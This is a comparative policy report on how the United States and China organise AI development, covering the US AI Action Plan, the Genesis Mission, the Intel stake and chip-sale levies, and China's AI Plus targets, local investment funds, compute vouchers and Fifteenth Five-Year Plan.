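# US and Chinese approaches to AI development: execution by firms, coordination by the state, and the idea of a race

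## The two countries' AI policies and the terms of the comparison

The United States and China are the two main centres of artificial intelligence (AI) development. Both governments expect AI to drive economic growth and want their country's systems used abroad, but they divide the work between state and firms differently. In the United States, private companies decide most of what to build, and the federal government mainly removes obstacles and buys what they produce. In China, the national authorities set targets and direct funds, infrastructure and local governments towards them, while firms build most of the models and products.

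This report calls the American pattern *execution-led* because the government sets a broad direction and removes obstacles, firms and agencies choose the means, and success is judged by speed and results. Washington has no official doctrine of that name. The report calls the Chinese pattern *central coordination*, which does not imply that the state runs the firms. These labels can make the two countries sound more opposed than they are. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of China specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source AI despite the safety risks. He saw the largest difference in the role of the state.

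The comparison raises three questions. Do the two labels fit what the governments do? Which arrangement does better, and at what, since inventing AI and getting a whole economy to use it may require different strengths? What does calling the competition a "race" add or distort? The term is already disputed. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), China technology specialist Kyle Chan and former White House official R. David Edelman both found it too simple, though Edelman added that some people on each side do see a race.

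### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in spring 2026. Before Mythos was released, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about model security, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

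Training and running such models takes *compute*, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, for example, are very large American data centres that run mostly on natural gas. Edelman observed that the industry now measures the size of these sites by the electricity they draw, in megawatts or gigawatts, instead of by the number of chips. In Chinese policy documents, the narrower term "intelligent compute" means processing power designed for AI.

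An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Edelman likened a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe, but warned that some developers who call a model open publish its weights and withhold its training data. American companies have told Edelman privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but will do so anyway because they cost about 5% as much as the American alternatives.

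*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. A single system that could replace an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer without loss of quality would be a candidate. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people, such as a system better at science than every living scientist. Neither term has an agreed test. Edelman thinks a form of AGI arguably exists already, and expects no clear moment of arrival. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which English texts often translate as AGI, literally means "general-purpose AI". The writer Johanna Costigan pointed out in the DigiChina forum that "general" here refers to the range of uses, whereas American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence. A Chinese official and the head of an American laboratory may therefore both endorse "AGI" but mean different things by it.

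A *general-purpose technology* is one that many sectors can use and that keeps improving as they adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. Most of its economic value came from the factories and households that used it, which is why the spread of such a technology matters as well as its invention. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the Chinese government sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

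*Industrial policy* is government action meant to change which industries grow, through subsidies, procurement, rules or finance. China has practised it for decades, but the United States uses it too, so subsidies alone do not distinguish the two systems. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, recounts that the US government awarded the chipmaker Intel $8 billion in direct funding under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and later demanded a 10% stake in the company before paying the remaining two thirds.

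### Who decides in the United States

No single body makes American AI policy. The president directs the executive branch through executive orders and White House staff, and the main responsibility for AI has moved among the staff several times. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Advisor and David Sacks, then the "AI czar", an informal title for the president's lead official on AI (ChinaTalk, *China's New AI Plan*). Sacks has since become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, coordinated the departments for eight months. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff changes left. In early October 2026 President Trump gave the czar's role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also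 leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" set up to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

Federal agencies do the detailed work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the Action Plan as applying mainly to these agencies and secondarily to private companies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, helps lead policy on AI in classified and military systems. The Commerce Department runs a programme that helps groups of American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. However, formal duties are an imperfect guide to influence. Treasury Secretary Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but he was the point of contact when Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*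 (2026)).

Congress can bind companies by statute but has rarely done so on AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, enacted in January 2021, directed federal agencies. In December 2024, a House task force issued 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and many of the recommendations were close to what the White House later proposed, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). In late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and states had written their own (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*). California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. State AI laws have put the states in direct conflict with the White House, which has tried to stop such laws with an executive order.

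Companies make the largest decisions about what to build and how much to spend. The most important are the AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train frontier models, and the cloud companies, which rent out compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took nearly 82% of American providers' cloud infrastructure revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Jernite and colleagues. Cloud companies also invest in the labs, often with computing credits instead of cash, which ties a lab to its investor's data centres. In June 2026, Chan cited estimates that American spending on new data centres and computing infrastructure would reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027.

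Washington's power over these companies comes largely from its ability to buy their services and to restrict access to them. Federal agencies committed roughly $7 billion to cloud contracts in the 2022 fiscal year. Restriction is easy because a handful of providers control access to the leading models, so a contract dispute or a national-security designation against one of them can affect users throughout the economy. Jernite and colleagues conclude that the federal government can mostly either amplify what the big companies do or interrupt it.

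### Who decides in China

China has a clearer chain of command, with the Communist Party at the top. The Politburo, the Party's senior policy body, ranks one step above the State Council, the government's highest executive organ, which supervises 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments. Beijing has issued national Five-Year Plans since 1953. The Party's Central Committee first makes recommendations for each plan, and the government's outline must follow them. The National People's Congress then votes to approve the plan, though its delegates have little leverage in practice, according to ChinaTalk. Regions and departments report to the Central Committee on how they are carrying out the plan.

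Two agencies below the State Council matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency, and the State Council made it the coordinator of AI Plus, the August 2025 initiative to spread AI through industry, science, services and government. The NDRC also has influence over the provinces, which must submit their development plans to the State Council's planning authorities for alignment with the national plan, according to EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The NDRC works with other bodies to turn general aims into plans for particular sectors. It did this with the National Energy Administration in *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), available in CSET's translation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or industry ministry, deals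 more directly with manufacturers and technology suppliers. In January 2025 it and the finance ministry set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), with capital from state-owned enterprises. A third body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, regulates online content and has issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

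Provinces and cities cannot legislate against national rules, so China has no equivalent of the dispute between Washington and California. But local governments still choose which public data to release first and set the fees for it below a national ceiling. Some also invest in companies. The city of Hefei, for example, owns 36.8% of CXMT, a chip company that is the most valuable on the Chinese stock market. Following Beijing's targets can still lead to poor decisions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described in the DigiChina forum how local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or the capacity of the power grid. Central planners are now trying to regain control over where data centres are built.

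In China, companies build the models, and more of them do so than in the United States. Jernite and colleagues counted twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, against six American ones. All twelve had released at least one such model with open weights, while four of the six American organisations had kept theirs closed. The count measures how widely the ability to build large models has spread, not whose models are best. Cloud computing is also less concentrated in China, where the top three providers hold 52% of the market. That share and the American figure of 82% are calculated on different bases, so they allow only a rough comparison. State-owned enterprises have a larger role than any similar bodies in the United States, and China Telecom and China Mobile together hold more than a fifth of the Chinese cloud market.

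The state's control over private companies is harder to judge from an organisation chart. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argued in the DigiChina forum that officials use procurement rules and subsidies to make the politically favoured option the cheapest, rather than ordering firms to build particular models or adopt particular chips. He said firms then adopt that option before anyone formally requires it.

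### The main policy documents since 2017

The documents below differ in force, so reading them as pairs would be a mistake. The American AI Action Plan is a list of recommendations that agencies still have to negotiate among themselves, though it describes the bureaucratic steps in more detail than its Chinese counterpart. AI Plus is an instruction from the State Council to every ministry and province. The Five-Year Plan binds government bodies across China. It sets binding targets in areas such as public services and security, but its targets for industrial development are indicative, and officials are to pursue them by creating favourable conditions.

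- **July 2017, China.** The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **2024, China.** "AI Plus" first appeared, as a broad slogan, in the government's annual work report (SCMP's *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth*).
- **January 2025, United States.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which revoked several of President Biden's AI directives and called for a new national strategy (Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*).
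- **23 July 2025, United States.** The strategy came out as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).
- **26 August 2025, China.** The State Council published its AI Plus directive, with numerical targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030 (State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025)).
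- **December 2025, United States.** Trump signed the order against state AI laws (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)).
- **March 2026, China.** The legislature passed the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March, and the government published it a day later (MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026)). By Chorzempa's count it mentions AI 52 times; the previous plan had six mentions.
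- **2 June 2026, United States.** Trump signed an order whose title paired innovation with security (The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). Four weeks earlier Goldman (2026) had reported in *Fortune* that the administration was close to adopting many of the oversight policies it had once rejected.
- **October 2026, United States.** The White House gave Clayton's new task force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for them. Clayton described the aim as making sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the American people's interests come first (Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026)).

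## What it means to call the American approach execution-led

An "execution-led" approach is one in which the government sets the direction and leaves the means to firms and agencies. The label has no settled source, and most writers on American AI speak of the market or the private sector instead. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news outlet, called the market the primary force in American AI, with the government guiding it through policy and grants. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Konstantinos Komaitis described a market-driven agenda that rests on private enterprise. A commentary in Asia Times described a state that funds research and enforces rules but does not centrally direct development.

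Some people have used similar words to describe China's strength. In *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, Barrett (2018) reported that Lee, a computer scientist turned venture capitalist, believed AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China had the advantage. Lee later gave a more mixed assessment, telling a San Francisco conference, according to VentureBeat, that China would come to dominate consumer AI applications and robot manufacturing, while the United States would keep its lead in research and in adoption by businesses. Lee was talking about how quickly products reach users, whereas "execution-led" describes how a country divides the work between state and firms, so a country could fit the label and still be slow to put AI to use.

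To call the American approach execution-led is to make three claims: firms decide which AI technology to develop, investors and companies pay for it, and the government contributes mainly by lifting rules and speeding up approvals. Any of these can be true without the others. When a chipmaker builds a factory with a federal grant, the company chooses the technology but the public shares the cost. When a government agency buys access to a chatbot, the supplier still decides how the product works, even though the agency is spending public money and isn't removing any regulatory obstacles.

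### The Action Plan of July 2025

The second Trump administration began by removing obstacles. On his first day in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In it he told agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or withdraw anything that conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

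The resulting plan, whose full text Chiang has republished, covers 30 policy areas. Its introduction describes the contents as goals for "near-term execution by the Federal government", meaning work by agencies. For companies, the plan calls for the government to create conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish".

Counts of the plan's actions vary. GovCIO's *One Year Later* gives more than 90, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives 103. Curl, who sorted the actions by agency, found between 125 and 150, depending on how actions shared by several agencies are counted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the actions rely on tools federal agencies already have. At the plan's launch, Trump signed three executive orders that gave some of the actions legal effect. The orders dealt with data-centre permits,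 AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.

The plan most clearly supports the claim about private choice, stating that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". It also sets no budget, which fits the claim about private money, though only by omission. Removing obstacles is a less accurate description of the plan. One section does ask the Office of Management and Budget to work with every agency on repealing rules that hinder AI. But the plan also identifies slow adoption in large organisations as a bottleneck and calls for a coordinated federal effort to overcome it, with standards groups for sectors such as healthcare and agriculture. It proposes a military-funded research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and suggests exploring a project to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. It also adds a restriction,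 advising agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The fullest audit of the plan, by the Wilson Center, covers the period to 27 August 2026. Of the 103 recommendations, the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence, but some may have gone ahead in secret, since several concern security. "Completed" is a modest standard, because an agency could meet it with a public administrative output such as published guidance or a new programme.

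**Permitting and power.** Trump's Executive Order 14318 told agencies to offer federal land for data centres and to bring qualifying projects into FAST-41, a process that coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects. According to the American Public Power Association, the land can include military bases, and the Army had to consider whether data centres needed a new nationwide permit. The first data-centre project to enter FAST-41 was a QTS expansion in Richmond, followed by a technology campus in Ohio. The Department of Energy had identified 16 possible federal sites in April 2025, before the plan came out, and later selected four for a first round. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power generation.

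In these projects the government provides land and faster reviews, and a company builds. The electricity grid involves more public money. The Department of Energy offered about $1.9 billion to upgrade transmission lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. By late August 2026 the Wilson Center had found no completed data centre, no added megawatts and no measurable reduction in waiting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed this more on how hard it generally is to build infrastructure in the United States than on the administration.

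**Procurement.** The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has produced some of the clearest results. It negotiated government-wide agreements with AI suppliers, and in August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can test and use commercial models at no cost to their agencies (GovCIO lists it among the plan's main programmes). The Pentagon's separate platform, GenAI.mil, had passed 1.5 million users by June 2026. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found that federal AI contracts had grown significantly, partly in line with the plan's priorities.

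It is less certain whether agencies are buying well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Procurement also favours companies with enough money to wait for a contract. The Wilson Center observed that even a well-funded start-up may go through two rounds of fundraising in the time a new supplier needs to win one government contract.

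The Commerce Department's AI export programme is based on Executive Order 14320. Companies propose packages of chips, models, software and applications, and the department selects some as priority packages for government support. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, can then offer credit or political risk insurance. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* contrasts this active promotion of the industry with the Biden administration's practice of largely leaving companies to promote their own products. By late August 2026, Commerce had received 78 applications but had not publicly named any priority packages, and neither lender had announced financing for one.

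The National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors contribute to it, and it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The foundation is also putting $380 million into a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely.

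The plan also proposed widening access to compute through a financial market in which users could buy it for immediate or future delivery, as traders do with commodities. The government has not created one. In August 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing AI infrastructure. These platforms would similarly treat compute as a financial asset, but they would not by themselves give a small laboratory a place to buy computing time.

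The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and less on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies and foreign governments. On this record, "execution-led" describes the companies better than it describes the agencies. The administration set up programmes quickly, but there is much less evidence that they have delivered results.

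### Cases of central direction

#### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), lets the energy secretary set priorities within the Department of Energy. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields that had to include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then worked with other agencies to expand the list, which the department must review every year. Participating agencies are to research these challenges on a single platform run by the department. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific datasets, AI models and tools for automated experiments. The department had 270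 days to show it working on at least one challenge.

A year later, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the contributors named in October (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The mission had 297 projects in its first year, by the Department of Energy's count (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The latest second-phase awards were worth $159 million (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

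Congress has limited the mission's growth. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee instead proposed capping Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that it could not succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". Agencies committed their $5 billion without a dedicated appropriation for 2027, which suggests that much of the money comes from existing budgets. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

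Genesis contradicts the claim that the money is private, since agencies have committed twice as much as companies. It also contradicts the claim that the government's role is to remove obstacles, because the government is building and running its own platform. It has less effect on companies' freedom to choose what they build. Officials choose the scientific problems, but companies supply many of the models and still decide what to develop for their other customers.

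#### The stake in Intel

In August 2025, Intel formally agreed to the government's demand for a share of the company in return for subsidies. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for a stake of just under 10%, all from awards that the company had already won but not yet received. The Action Plan, published a month earlier, had asked the Commerce Department to seek a strong return for taxpayers on chip subsidies and to drop unrelated conditions, but had not mentioned buying shares.

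This clearly contradicts the claim of private money. It affects private choice less, because the government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But the government also obtained the right to buy another 5% of the company at a fixed price if Intel's share of its contract-manufacturing business fell below 51%. That makes it more costly for Intel to sell its factories, one of the largest strategic decisions the company could face. Whether the stake also contradicts the claim of obstacle removal depends on what it is compared with, since Intel was already due to receive the same money as a grant and only the government's ownership was new.

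#### A share of chip sales to China

Also in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in exchange for export licences. In December Trump announced that the government would take 25% from sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. This arrangement contradicts the claim that the government removes obstacles, because the government imposed the barrier itself and then charged companies for an exemption. It is consistent with the claim that private money funds AI development, since the payments go from firms to the state and do not fund that development. Officials also do not decide how Nvidia designs its chips, though they do decide which ones it may sell in China.

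The deal is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, in which the administration promised to close gaps in its semiconductor export controls. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* pointed out this contradiction when Nvidia won permission to resume selling its H20 chip. It added that Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, so the US government's share of the sales could bring in very little.

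#### Centralising federal data

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, a research group at George Washington University, has argued that the United States is copying China's approach to centralised data, and that this puts privacy, security and democratic accountability at risk. In March 2025 Trump ordered agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified agency records and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud, so the order is weak evidence about AI policy. Genesis is a better example because its platform combines scientific datasets from across the government specifically to train AI models.

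Pooling data leaves firms free to choose what to build and does not replace their investment. Whether it counts as removing an obstacle is less clear. It does remove one for researchers who could not previously use another agency's data, and the Action Plan itself refers to breaking down "silos". But the government is also creating a resource that it controls, and some of the barriers it removes protect people's privacy. If every such project counts as removing an obstacle, no such project could be evidence against the claim.

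### Are these exceptions?

Defenders of the label can reply that these are exceptions within a system that private companies direct. This reply is convincing on money. The $5 billion that agencies have committed to Genesis is about 0.5% of the trillion dollars that Chan expected American companies to spend on data centres and computing in 2027. The Intel stake is larger but still tiny compared with that spending. The government could withdraw from both without stopping the construction of data centres.

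The reply also largely holds for private choice. No official in the four cases told a laboratory what kind of frontier model to train. Jernite and colleagues offer a reason why this might last, citing Allan and Nahm's research on green industries. It found that governments tend to let companies lead, and to give them open-ended support, when a few firms dominate an uncertain technology. American AI fits both conditions. Jernite and colleagues describe the government and the dominant firms as dependent on each other, and do not conclude that the state is weak.

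Washington has also limited who may use a model. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The next month, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to security weaknesses had departed from the plan and caused uncertainty in the market. The administration has nonetheless kept its general preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke in favour of this approach in September, at the launch of a new executive order and an accord with the industry.

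The Action Plan includes export finance, shared research computing and federal investment in AI for science, so these are part of American policy rather than exceptions to a policy of removing obstacles. The Intel stake and the chip payments look more like improvised bargains, since neither is in the plan. But the government obtained both by using its existing powers over subsidies and export licences, and it could use those powers again with other companies. "Execution-led" is accurate in the sense that companies choose and pay for most American AI. It is misleading if it suggests that the government only removes obstacles, because the government also buys, lends, builds and sometimes takes a share.

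## What it means to call the Chinese approach centrally coordinated

The label "centrally coordinated" fits Chinese AI policy only if Beijing's targets change what ministries, provinces and cities actually do.

### The AI Plus targets

In the AI Plus directive of August 2025, the State Council called for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. The State Council also called for China to become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035, but set no numerical target for that goal.

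Secondary accounts differ on what the directive's 70% target covers. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025) applies it to the adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* applies it to the "deep integration" of AI with those areas, and ChinaTalk applies it to the share of the country that will have adopted AI devices and agents. The directive lists integration with the six areas (science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation) as a separate goal with no percentage. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) correctly links the 70% to terminals and agents. The State Council's Chinese wording, which refers to "applications such as" terminals and agents, is slightly looser than some translations.

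The State Council also did not say what the percentage is a share of, which could be people, households, companies or devices. A city might reach 70% quickly if it counted residents with a recent phone, but be far from it if it counted factories using AI agents. ChinaTalk concluded that nobody can measure the targets objectively, but expected officials to respond to them by creating programmes that show their commitment.

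### From the State Council to a company

Manufacturing shows how a national goal passes from the State Council to central bodies and local officials. In the directive, the State Council asked for AI throughout industry, from design to production and operation. Eight central bodies followed with a joint plan for manufacturing on 7 January 2026 (Cui and Zuo 2026, *人工智能+制造”政策指挥棒+政府投资基金组合拳*). In CSET's translation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* calls for manufacturers to be using three to five general-purpose models and for officials to select 1,000 benchmark companies. American Affairs also lists targets of 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, but it interprets such numbers as signs of Beijing's priorities and says local officials are left to work out the details.

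Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, published its own AI Plus plan in December 2025. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) brings the national 70% target forward from 2027 to 2026 and sets a target of 80% for 2027. The city assigned each task to named bureaus, put its executive vice mayor in charge of coordination and gave the daily work to the local counterpart of the NDRC, the national planning agency. It encouraged its districts to add their own support measures. A later plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2030.

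The December plan also changes the incentives of managers at state-owned companies. When Chongqing assesses these companies, it will count as profit any AI spending they book as research costs. Research spending normally reduces profit, so a manager judged on profit has a reason to put it off. The rule removes that reason without requiring any company to buy a particular system.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund buys shares in companies and focuses on early-stage projects, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early stage* (2025). It has 60 billion yuan to invest over 13 years, or about 4.6 billion a year if it spends evenly. TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* reported that nearly all of this money came from the third phase of China's state-backed chip fund. The chip fund's 19 shareholders include the finance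 ministry and the largest state banks (TrendForce).

American Affairs writes that provinces have to match the AI fund's money. This is hard to reconcile with TMTPost's account, in which the chip fund is the only limited partner, so any matching would have to happen in individual investments. More generally, American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get access to national capital. Local officials then need results to show for that money.

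Local governments also run their own funds. In January 2026, Shanghai's three main industry funds chose 17 smaller funds from 53 applicants, six of them for AI and the rest for chips and biomedicine. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the city's planned contribution at 4.71 billion yuan and the total size of the 17 funds at 22.89 billion, so other investors are expected to supply almost four yuan for every yuan from the city. One district of Tianjin has a 1 billion yuan AI fund, financed by a state-owned investment company (Taibo's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026)). Beijing has tried to gain more influence over this money. Cui and Zuo describe trial measures from early 2026 for guiding and evaluating where government investment funds put their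 capital.

### Compute vouchers

Cities can also help a company directly by paying part of the cost of renting data-centre time to train or run a model. The NDRC encouraged these "compute vouchers" in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities now issue them. Under a 60% subsidy, for example, the city pays 6 million yuan of a 10 million yuan bill.

The percentages differ from city to city. The table applies the rates reported in American Affairs to the same 10 million yuan bill, ignoring any cap on the subsidy.

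| City and condition | Share the city covers | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, foreign-made computing hardware | 30% | 7 million yuan |
| Beijing, Chinese-made computing hardware | 40% | 6 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, established company | 50% | 5 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, start-up | up to 60% | 4 million yuan |
| Hangzhou | up to 60% | 4 million yuan |
| Shanghai, training costs | 80% | 2 million yuan |

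A voucher's upper limit can matter more than the percentage it covers. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, or roughly 1 to 1.5 million yuan, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. With a limit of 1.5 million yuan, the company in the example would still pay 8.5 million. Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, has offered up to 8 million yuan, enough to cover the full 60%. The institute concludes that vouchers can help a start-up train a small, specialised model or run an existing one, but not train a large general-purpose model.

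The voucher rules also serve national aims. Beijing's vouchers cover a smaller share of the bill for foreign hardware, so a company with a 10 million yuan bill pays 1 million yuan more if it uses foreign hardware. This favours Chinese chipmakers without banning their competitors. Since 2024, many cities have also issued "model vouchers", which help companies buy access to existing AI models. Companies can spend these only on models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so a developer that wants subsidised customers has to register its models first.

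Cities and provinces also compete by subsidizing developers, graduates and consumers. Hangzhou pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, gives recent graduates a year of free housing, then cuts their rent by 70% in the second year and 50% in the third. Zhejiang pays consumers up to 15% of the price of home robots, smart glasses and similar devices, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies*.

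### Why officials compete, and how this differs from Soviet planning

Local officials win promotion by producing visible achievements in sectors that Beijing has marked as strategic, and they have to do so before their term ends. According to ChinaTalk, ambitious officials study documents such as the AI Plus directive for signs of what the leadership will favour. A city that offers more generous vouchers may attract companies from its neighbours, and its leaders can then report new firms, investment and data centres to their superiors. Officials also copy policies that have succeeded elsewhere.

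A slogan can be enough to start this process. In July 2025, a month before the directive, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) described AI Plus as a "policy meme" that helped officials and companies mobilise resources, although it did not yet assign duties to ministries. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, had already responded with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

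Other provinces have set larger targets. Jiangsu wants its AI industry to pass 1 trillion yuan by 2027 (Huanqiu's *江苏提出目标:2027年人工智能产业规模迈过万亿元大关* (2026)), and Zhejiang has also set a 1 trillion yuan target for its AI industry. For AI devices alone, Zhejiang aims for more than 500 billion yuan in company revenue by 2027, while Shandong aims for about 400 billion in 2026, according to China Electronics News (2026). Provinces may define an "AI industry" differently, so the totals are better evidence of ambition than of relative size.

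Chinese AI companies choose their products, compete for customers and can take advantage of subsidies from rival local governments. The State Council's 70% target applies to the whole country, and no company has to deliver a set share of it. In Soviet planning, by contrast, central officials set output quotas for state-owned enterprises, allocated their materials and fixed most prices. An enterprise could not move to another region for a better offer and rarely went out of business for lack of customers.

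In *Organizing and Launching the Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign*, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed 22 computing technologies in which it wanted progress by 2026 and invited companies and research institutes to apply for subsidies. The state chose the problems, but companies could decide whether to take part.

Five-Year Plans are a legacy of the Soviet model, as Ben Murphy of CSET observed in the DigiChina forum. But Murphy found that the current plan gives companies more power, promising leading firms greater autonomy over technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects. He saw this as a response to a long-standing weakness. Universities and state institutes make a larger share of discoveries in China than in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to turn those discoveries into products.

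### The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the computing network and registration

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan extends AI Plus to 2030 and groups the resources it needs under computing power, algorithms and data. For computing power, Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, lists government purchases of computing services, a national system for monitoring and scheduling capacity, and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. For algorithms, the government wants more efficient training methods and "pathways towards general AI". For data, it plans a national inventory and high-quality datasets for sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance. The plan sets a target of 500,000 new 5G-Advanced base stations but no numerical target for computing capacity or AI adoption, so the percentages in the AI Plus directive remain the clearest national measure.

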